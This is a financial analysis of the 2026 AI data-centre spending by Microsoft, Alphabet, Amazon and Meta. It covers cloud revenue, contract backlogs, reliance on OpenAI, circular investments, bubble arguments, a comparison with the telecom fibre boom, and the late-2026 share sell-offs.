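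Azure's revenue was $33.17 billion in the September quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). That was about $10.8 billion more than a year earlier. Google Cloud's revenue rose by more than $15 billion, to about $31 billion. At an annual rate, the two increases total about $105 billion.

Microsoft and Alphabet spent about $209 billion in 2025. By the model above, with running costs at a third of revenue, that investment needs $57 billion of extra revenue a year, or $90 billion if servers last three years. The growth in cloud revenue exceeds both figures, even without AI's contribution to advertising and office software. This comparison makes the investment look somewhat better than it is, because part of the new revenue comes from ordinary cloud services and from equipment bought in other years. Google's new cloud revenue may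 also include sales of complete TPU systems, which cost more to supply than rented computing.

The two companies plan to spend about $370 billion in 2026. That spending requires another $101 billion of revenue a year, or $158 billion if servers last three years. To bring in the first amount, their cloud revenue would have to grow by as much as it did in the past year. To bring in the second, it would have to grow by one and a half times that amount.

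None of these figures separates AI from the rest of the business. Microsoft has come closest to giving a separate figure. In April, it put the annual run rate of its AI business, the latest revenue scaled up to a full year, at more than $37 billion, up 123%. Alphabet said in February that AI products for businesses were bringing in "billions" a quarter, and that revenue from products built on its generative models had grown nearly 400%, but it didn't give the starting figure.

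Microsoft 365 Copilot had over 30 million paid seats by July, twice as many as in January. At the list price, those seats are worth about $10.8 billion a year. Microsoft is also adding usage charges, so that customers pay more when AI agents do more work. The number of Copilot customers paying this way grew more than 75% in the September quarter, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Unlike a fixed monthly price, usage charges should help revenue keep pace with computing costs.

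### Gains in advertising

Meta has no large cloud business, so most of its return must come through advertising. Its $140 billion plan for 2026 must earn about $25 billion a year after running costs. Meta's revenue rose by about $13 billion in the third quarter from a year earlier, a yearly rate of more than $50 billion, but its costs rose too. Without the $10 billion legal charge, operating income would have risen by roughly $2.4 billion in the quarter. Meta acknowledged in October that its new AI model, Muse, takes a lot of computing power to run. It expects the model to become profitable once efficiency has improved tenfold and the model brings in enough revenue.

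Alphabet says its AI models match advertisements to long, complicated searches that used to be hard to earn money from. In February, it said that queries in AI Mode, its conversational form of search, were three times as long as traditional ones. Search revenue grew 17% in the December quarter and 19% in the March quarter. Growth then slowed to 17% in the June quarter and 12% in the September quarter, when analysts had expected 15%, as Chittum reported. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after the September-quarter results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled.

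Some investors feared that AI answers were replacing searches that carried advertisements. Growth rates alone cannot show whether AI is helping or hurting Search, because nobody knows how Search would have grown without it. One extra percentage point of Search growth is worth about $2.3 billion a year, while Alphabet's $200 billion plan has to earn about $36 billion after running costs. Advertising could provide some of that, but much of it has to come from the cloud business.

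### Contracted revenue and Hood's reply

Companies often defend their spending by pointing to their backlog. Microsoft's was $392 billion in September 2025, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. It jumped the next quarter, when Microsoft added OpenAI's $250 billion commitment and a smaller one from Anthropic.

| End of | Microsoft's backlog | Growth in a year | Growth without OpenAI | Due within 12 months | Average duration |
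|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $625 billion | 110% | 28% | 25% | about 2.5 years |
| March 2026 | $627 billion | 99% | 26% | 25% | about 2.5 years |
| June 2026 | $678 billion | 84% | 25% | 30% | 2.3 years |
| September 2026 | $677 billion | 73% | – | – | – |

On Microsoft's January call, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked how investors could be comfortable when the company spread the cost of servers over six years but its backlog had an average duration of 2.5 years. He was concerned that contracts would end years before Microsoft had recovered the cost of the servers.

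Hood answered that the average mixes very different contracts. Subscriptions to Microsoft 365 and business applications typically run for three years or less, which lowers the average. Azure contracts run longer, and they had raised it from about two years in the previous quarter. She said many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were under contract for most of their useful life, and that those under contract to some of its largest customers were "already sold for the entirety of their useful life." Hood added that margins on such contracts improve with time because Microsoft learns to run the equipment more efficiently. Nadella said that software improvements let older machines run the newest models, and that Microsoft spreads its purchases over many years instead of buying one generation all at once.

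The backlog figures are consistent with her answer. If contracts had an average of 2.5 years left and brought in revenue evenly, at least 40% of the backlog would fall due within 12 months. Microsoft expected only 25% to. The 2.5-year average therefore probably measures the time until revenue arrives, which averages three years for a six-year contract with even payments. Payments that start low and rise later would also lower the share due in the first 12 months.

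A contract for the full life of a GPU protects Microsoft against falling rental prices only if the customer can keep paying. Brent Thill of Jefferies raised that point next, asking about the 45% of the backlog, about $281 billion, that came from OpenAI.

Hood focused instead on the other 55% of the backlog, roughly $350 billion, which she said had grown 28% and came from many products, industries and countries. She said it was larger and more varied than most competitors' entire backlogs, and that Microsoft had "super high confidence in it". She called the relationship with OpenAI a great partnership, said Microsoft remained OpenAI's large-scale provider, and credited the relationship with keeping Microsoft at the front of AI development. She did not say how OpenAI would pay, or what Microsoft would do with the equipment if OpenAI couldn't.

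OpenAI's share has probably fallen since. All of the backlog's growth in the June quarter came from customers other than AI laboratories, and OpenAI was using up its commitment. If OpenAI signed no large new contract, its share was about 40% by June. Anthropic's $30 billion commitment, made in November 2025, was another 5% of the December total.

Google Cloud's backlog was $240 billion in December 2025, up 55% in three months, and AWS's was about $244 billion. Alphabet said its backlog came from a wide range of customers and that existing customers were spending over 30% more than they had committed. OpenAI's first contract with AWS, for $38 billion over seven years, equaled about 16% of AWS's December backlog.

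### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

OpenAI is already a very large source of revenue for Microsoft, which received $24.1 billion from it in the fiscal year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's own sales. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, based on Microsoft's filing, that the company received another $10 billion from OpenAI in the September quarter, about 11% of its total revenue. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows and devices.

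The estimate of Azure's growth without OpenAI depends on how much OpenAI paid Microsoft a year earlier. Assuming Microsoft counts all of OpenAI's payments as Azure revenue, the rest of Azure grew 41% if OpenAI paid $6 billion in the September quarter of 2025, and 26% if it paid $4 billion. The lower payment is more plausible, because that was the first quarter of fiscal 2026, a year in which payments were rising and averaged $6 billion a quarter. At $4 billion, OpenAI would account for more than half of Azure's increase.

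Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is even greater within its AI business. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis of Microsoft's filings that produced the 70% estimate. Dividing the $24.1 billion by the $37 billion run rate gives 65%, though the two figures cover different periods. Microsoft prefers a broader comparison, in which nearly 90% of its $214 billion of cloud revenue for the fiscal year came from customers other than the leading AI laboratories. Both can be true, since much of that cloud revenue comes from office software and ordinary computing. The narrower figure is more relevant for judging the return on new GPUs.

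OpenAI's unpaid Microsoft bills rose from $6.0 billion in June to $7.2 billion in September, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That is a little over two months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at the September quarter's rate, which is not unusual for a business customer. The profit on these sales is harder to judge because Microsoft does not disclose its margin on them, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026).

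### Investing in one's own customers

Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet all own stakes in AI companies that buy their computing power. These investments can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, the laboratory spends it all on renting the company's servers, and the servers cost $8 billion to supply. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $2 billion of profit, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. In cash, it has got its own $10 billion back and spent $8 billion, in return for a stake in the laboratory.

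The investment also raises the investor's reported free cash flow, because that figure includes the laboratory's payments but not the purchase of the stake. If the laboratory's valuation rises, the investor may also record a gain. Microsoft's profit for the June quarter included $3.2 billion from its stake in Anthropic.

The size of the investments limits this effect. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion by late 2025, but received $34.1 billion from it in the five quarters to September 2026. Most of that money must have come from OpenAI's users and other investors. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, so Microsoft's money could cover at most a sixth of that spending. Amazon's arrangement with OpenAI is more circular. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, and OpenAI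 added $100 billion to its $38 billion AWS contract. Amazon's investment could pay for more than a third of the $138 billion total.

Looking at one company at a time can understate the problem, because a customer may use one supplier's investment to pay another supplier. Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank promised OpenAI another $60 billion in the same funding round. OpenAI said its annualised revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, but it expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Unless its revenue more than doubled, it would need investors' money to cover part of that spending.

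Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. The two companies' computing bills total about $90 billion a year, half of the $177 billion in extra revenue that the original $650 billion plan requires. But some of that money already pays for older equipment, and some goes to other suppliers such as Oracle and CoreWeave, so the two companies would have to spend much more to provide half of the new revenue.

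Nadella seemed aware of the risk of taking every order. In October 2025 he said that each time Microsoft turned some business away, he felt better the day after. If OpenAI doesn't need some of its GPUs, Microsoft can use them for Microsoft products or rent them to other Azure customers, and it would probably find takers quickly while computing power is scarce. But if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had weakened, Microsoft would be looking for new customers at the same time as every other supplier.

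## Whether the spending is a bubble

People who call the AI building boom a bubble may mean that technology shares are overpriced, that companies are building more data centres than customers will use, or that the builders will earn a poor return. The first claim gained support in October and November 2026, when technology shares fell sharply. The second had little support, since Microsoft still could not meet demand in October, and the third will take years to settle.

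### Three separate claims

Shares are overpriced if buyers pay for more growth than the company later delivers, even if the company does well. Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment in the 1990s, has made a profit in most years since, but its shares did not regain their March 2000 peak until December 2025.

If a company builds too much capacity, equipment stands idle for lack of customers, but the company can still do well if demand catches up soon. Amazon, for example, had more warehouse space than it needed in 2022 and later grew into it.

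A company can also earn a poor return when all its servers are busy. Airlines often fill their planes and make little money because competition keeps fares close to costs. If competition does the same to computing prices, customers will get cheap computing at the expense of the companies' shareholders.

### Who held which view in February 2026

Bank of America (BofA) surveyed 162 fund managers between 6 and 12 February, just after Amazon announced its plan. Henderson (2026) reported in *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* that about 35% thought companies were overinvesting, the highest share in two decades of data. A quarter named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very damaging event. Yet the same managers were more optimistic than at any time since June 2021. Masoni (2026) reported in *Global investors stay 'uber-bullish' but warn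 companies are overinvesting* that they held only 3.4% of their assets in cash, close to January's record low.

Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025, before the 2026 plans, managers said for the first time in 20 years that companies were overinvesting.

Analysts expected earnings per share worldwide to grow 17% a year for five years, more than doubling, although profit margins were already at a record. BofA's European strategists doubted that AI companies could earn so much without taking profits from other businesses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Doubts around the AI revolution are emerging,’ BofA says*). Its American strategists predicted an "AI air pocket" later in 2026.

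The European team also noted that share prices implied American productivity growth of nearly 3% a year, while the Congressional Budget Office expected AI to add only 0.1% a year. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the first figure also includes productivity growth from sources other than AI.

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor, told Fortune that the market met three of his four tests for a bubble. The fourth, a surge in companies going public, was missing.

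Jassy and Pichai pointed to customers they could not yet serve, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the spending sustainable. Steve Lucas, head of the software company Boomi, accepted AI's potential but told Bloomberg that he would "passionately debate the economics", according to Advisor Perspectives. Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures said that such booms do not always end well but greatly stimulate the economy while they are growing. On that view, a bubble could benefit the public even if investors lost money.

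### Rivals who are afraid to stop

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Bloomberg that the four companies see AI computing as a market where the winner takes most or all of the business, and that "none of them is willing to lose". Companies in that position can together overspend even if each one acts sensibly.

Suppose two companies compete for $60 billion of income and each gets a share in proportion to what it spends. If both spend $10 billion, each makes a profit of $20 billion. If one raises its spending to $15 billion, its profit rises to $21 billion and its rival's falls to $14 billion. The rival then does better by matching the increase, which leaves each with a profit of $15 billion. If either company then went back to spending $10 billion alone, its profit would fall to $14 billion.

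This result depends on the market staying the same size. If the extra spending raised total income to $90 billion, each company would make $30 billion, more than before the race began. Both companies would be better off than before if total income rose above $70 billion.

Jassy's defence depends on the market growing. Fitzgerald quotes him calling AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" on Amazon's October results call. Jassy said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity would not last that long.

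Cloud revenue so far supports the case for the spending. *Amazon's eye-watering spending is overshadowing growth* (Nusca, 2026) reports that AWS's sales rose 39.3% to $45.98 billion in the third quarter. Together, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud took in about $39 billion more than a year earlier, an increase that cannot have come from taking business from one another. But OpenAI and Anthropic supplied a large part of that growth, and they still rely partly on investors' money. If investors stopped funding them, the market could shrink after the cloud companies had built for a larger one.

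### Gains that pass to customers

AI could be very useful and still earn its builders little if competition forces them to pass their savings on to customers. Alphabet cut the unit cost of running its Gemini models by 78% in 2025. If it lowered its prices by the same percentage, customers would have to use the models about four and a half times as much to keep its revenue the same.

The usual reply to claims of a bubble is that demand exceeds supply. Hood repeated this in October, according to Chittum, and GPU rental prices rose in early 2026, as they would in a real shortage. But a shortage keeps prices up only while it lasts, and the companies are spending heavily to end it. Prices after 2027, when much of the new capacity will be open, will be a better test of whether demand justifies the spending.

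Defenders also note that the companies are highly profitable. Gerut reported that Alphabet's net income grew 15% to $132.2 billion in 2025. Such profits make Alphabet much less likely to fail if AI disappoints. But most of the money comes from older businesses, so the profits don't show that the new data centres are a good investment.

The research firm Gartner doubts that even rapid revenue growth will be enough. It estimated in October that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return, according to Ma (2026), in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*. Counted from 2026, that averages $1.7 trillion a year. The three large clouds now take in a fraction of that, and much of their revenue does not come from AI. Gartner also warned that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure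 spending could be exposed to write-downs by 2030.

### Huang's defence

Huang sees orders from nearly every large data centre builder, so he is well placed to judge demand. He also has a financial interest in the spending continuing, because more than half of Nvidia's data centre revenue comes from hyperscale customers.

In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended CoreWeave, a heavily indebted cloud company, after its shares had fallen and the price of insuring its debt had jumped. He told Bloomberg that CoreWeave needed no financial backstop and that its "cost of capital is actually decreasing". Nvidia supplies CoreWeave and owns shares in it.

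Three weeks later, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record high, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Lenders usually charge a company more interest when this price rises, though the two are separate. The increase therefore undercut Huang's statement about this one customer's finances. It has little bearing on his claim that the hyperscalers can sustain their spending, because they have far larger profits than CoreWeave and less debt relative to their earnings.

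### How the telecom boom ended

In the late 1990s, American telecom companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre, much of it with borrowed money. Executives often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate, compared with eightfold at the true rate.

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom filed that July after disclosing a huge accounting fraud. Its bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time.

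The fibre outlasted its builders and later carried video and cloud traffic. New owners could make money from it because they had paid so little. A cable that cost $1 billion and earns $50 million a year returns 5% to its builder, but 25% to someone who buys it out of bankruptcy for $200 million.

| | Telecom builders around 2000 | The four companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unused capacity | most new fibre carried no traffic | demand exceeds supply |
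| Funding | mainly debt and new shares | mainly operating cash flow, with growing debt |
| Asset life | decades for fibre | about six years for servers, 25–40 for buildings |

The comparison with the fibre boom fails most clearly on unused capacity. By common estimates, American companies were using only around 5% of their long-distance fibre after the crash. That figure overstates the waste, because extra strands cost little once a company has dug the trench, but there was still a glut, and bandwidth prices collapsed. AI chips also sometimes sit idle in 2026, but usually because data centres lack the electricity to run them. However, a shortage of computing capacity in 2026 does not guarantee customers for the data centres that open in 2028.

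Technical progress could cause a glut of computing power, much as it did with optical fibre. New equipment let each strand of fibre carry many more signals, so companies needed fewer strands than they had planned. Better algorithms and faster chips likewise reduce the computing power each AI task needs. So far, customers have responded by giving AI more and longer tasks.

The four companies look much better funded than the telecom builders were, although three of them had negative free cash flow by the autumn. The finances of CoreWeave and other specialist cloud companies are more like those of the telecom builders. In both booms, suppliers have also helped fund their customers. Lucent and Nortel, which made telecom equipment, lent customers money to buy it and lost heavily when those customers failed. Nvidia invests in companies that use its chips, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang,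 said in February that its $100 billion agreement with OpenAI was "never a commitment".

Servers have shorter useful lives than fibre and will be worth much less after ten years, so a failed AI boom would leave behind less of value, mainly buildings and power connections. But a glut of servers would also end sooner if companies stopped buying, because most of today's chips would be obsolete within about six years. Unused fibre depressed telecom prices for much longer.

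### How the February predictions turned out

Luria's account of the race held up well, since none of the four companies made a real cut to its spending plans. Amazon's shares fell in February and Meta's in April, yet both companies later raised their plans. Microsoft lowered its forecast, but only because of lease accounting and late deliveries.

BofA's prediction of an "air pocket" was right if it meant a fall in share prices late in the year. The Nasdaq-100 closed November at 27,065, 13.7% below its October peak of 31,361 but still up 7.2% for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). There was no matching fall in cloud revenue or in the companies' spending plans.

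The sign of a bubble that Lamont had found missing, a flood of stock listings, began to appear, though so far only two very large companies are involved. Anthropic went public in November, and OpenAI is preparing for a possible listing in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

### Share reactions from April to October

The companies' shares reacted inconsistently to their spending. In April all four signalled that heavy investment would continue. Goldman (2026) reported in *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* that Alphabet's and Amazon's shares rose on strong cloud growth, while Meta's fell sharply and Microsoft's slipped. In July Microsoft's shares jumped 15.5% in a day.

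| Company | After the January–February results | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | −10% | slipped | about +4% after hours |
| Alphabet | −0.55% | rose | almost −13% |
| Amazon | −5.6% | rose | about −7% after hours |

Alphabet's share price drop on 29 October erased about $500 billion of market value and was the worst trading day in the company's history, according to Chittum. News about spending does not explain the drop well, because Alphabet had left its 2026 plan unchanged when it reported its results the day before. In February, its shares had hardly moved when it announced a plan more than 50% above analysts' forecasts.

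Search better explains the fall in Alphabet's market value. Search revenue grew 12% to $63.4 billion, when analysts had expected 15% growth. The shortfall was about $1.7 billion for the quarter, or almost $7 billion a year. Alphabet's market value fell by more than 70 times that amount, so investors must have changed their minds about the company's long-term prospects. Many of them feared that it would lose searches to AI answers. That is close to the danger BofA's strategists described in February, and it would hurt Alphabet more if AI succeeded than if it failed.

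The spending still matters, because advertising profits help pay for it. Alphabet had just reported negative free cash flow for the second quarter in a row. Investors had more reason to worry about that with Search growing 12% than when it was growing 17–19%.

Amazon's results were also mixed. AWS beat expectations, and the company kept its $220 billion spending plan for 2026. But advertising growth, at 12%, and the forecast for holiday-quarter operating profit were both below analysts' expectations. Amazon's profit forecast had disappointed in February too, when its shares also fell. This time Amazon also said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, so its results, unlike Alphabet's, don't show that spending played only a small part in the fall in its shares.

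BofA suggested in February that AI could also reduce advertising by putting consumers out of work. Unemployment was only 4.0% in November, so job losses are unlikely to explain much of the weakness.

Microsoft, which depends far less on advertising, beat forecasts for both revenue and profit, and its shares rose. As in July, the rise could reflect either Azure's growth, which was 48%, or lower spending, since Microsoft spent less than analysts had predicted and lowered its spending forecast for the year.

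### The November sell-off

Shares fell much more widely on 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning it had fallen at least 10% from its peak. Nvidia was down 9% and AMD 15% during the day. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked the falls to the vote, while Reuters also mentioned financing, construction delays and doubts about returns.

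UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity it expected the United States to add in 2028. A limit on building would hurt chip suppliers but make existing data centres more valuable, because capacity would be scarcer. To the extent that the vote caused the sell-off, the sell-off is evidence that share prices had assumed years of rapid construction, not that there is too much capacity.

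Some investors welcomed a slower pace. A week earlier, *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) had quoted a Wall Street veteran who called such constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". Slower construction would give demand more time to catch up with supply.

Fund managers became much more cautious between BofA's November and February surveys, which the table compares. The figures come from John's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (2026), Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) and Henderson. The last row is the percentage of managers who hold more technology shares than their benchmark, minus the percentage who hold fewer.

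| BofA survey | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are overinvesting | about 35% | 38% |
| An AI bubble is the biggest tail risk | 25% | 34% |
| Net overweight in technology | 5% | 12% |

The last figure had been 37% in October, so managers cut their technology holdings by the most since 2006. Even so, they held more technology than in February, when fewer of them feared a bubble. Managers' stated views about a bubble are therefore a poor guide to their holdings.

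Fund managers' fears also change faster than the prospects of buildings meant to last 25 years could. The share naming an AI bubble as the top risk rose more than fivefold between April and June, according to *AI bubble fears skyrocket 400% for fund managers* (Dew, 2026), and stood at 23% in October.

In the November survey, 52% of managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, by the middle of May 2027. In the same survey, 38% thought hyperscalers' bonds were the most likely source of a credit crisis, compared with 30% for private lending, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

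### The market in early December

Technology shares recovered part of their losses in late November. On 1 December Luke Lango, a technology analyst, told Xinhua that sellers were "running out of ammunition" (*U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026).

Three days later the Nasdaq fell 2.4% after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target and roughly the same as two months earlier. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* reports that Lango now called this arguably the worst news since the sell-off began, because the case for AI shares assumes that demand grows exponentially. CoreWeave lost 12.2%, and Oracle, which has a $300 billion data centre contract with OpenAI, lost 9.5%. Nvidia's 7.8% fall had other causes too, including a delayed quarterly filing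 and fears of tighter export controls.

OpenAI's revenue had still grown about two and a half times since the end of 2025, and two flat months is a short period to judge from. Lango thought customers were probably moving to other AI providers, because Anthropic was still growing well. That shift would help Amazon and Google, Anthropic's main suppliers, but do little to help Microsoft and Oracle, which have built capacity specifically for OpenAI.

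Rising interest rates are a separate danger for the weaker builders. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, had dismissed CoreWeave's troubles in October as the latest in three years of false alarms. But he also told CNBC that the riskiest projects could not be financed indefinitely as rates rose, and that he did not know whether another quarter or half a percentage point would be too much for them. At the start of December, traders saw a nearly 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates by a quarter point at its next meeting.
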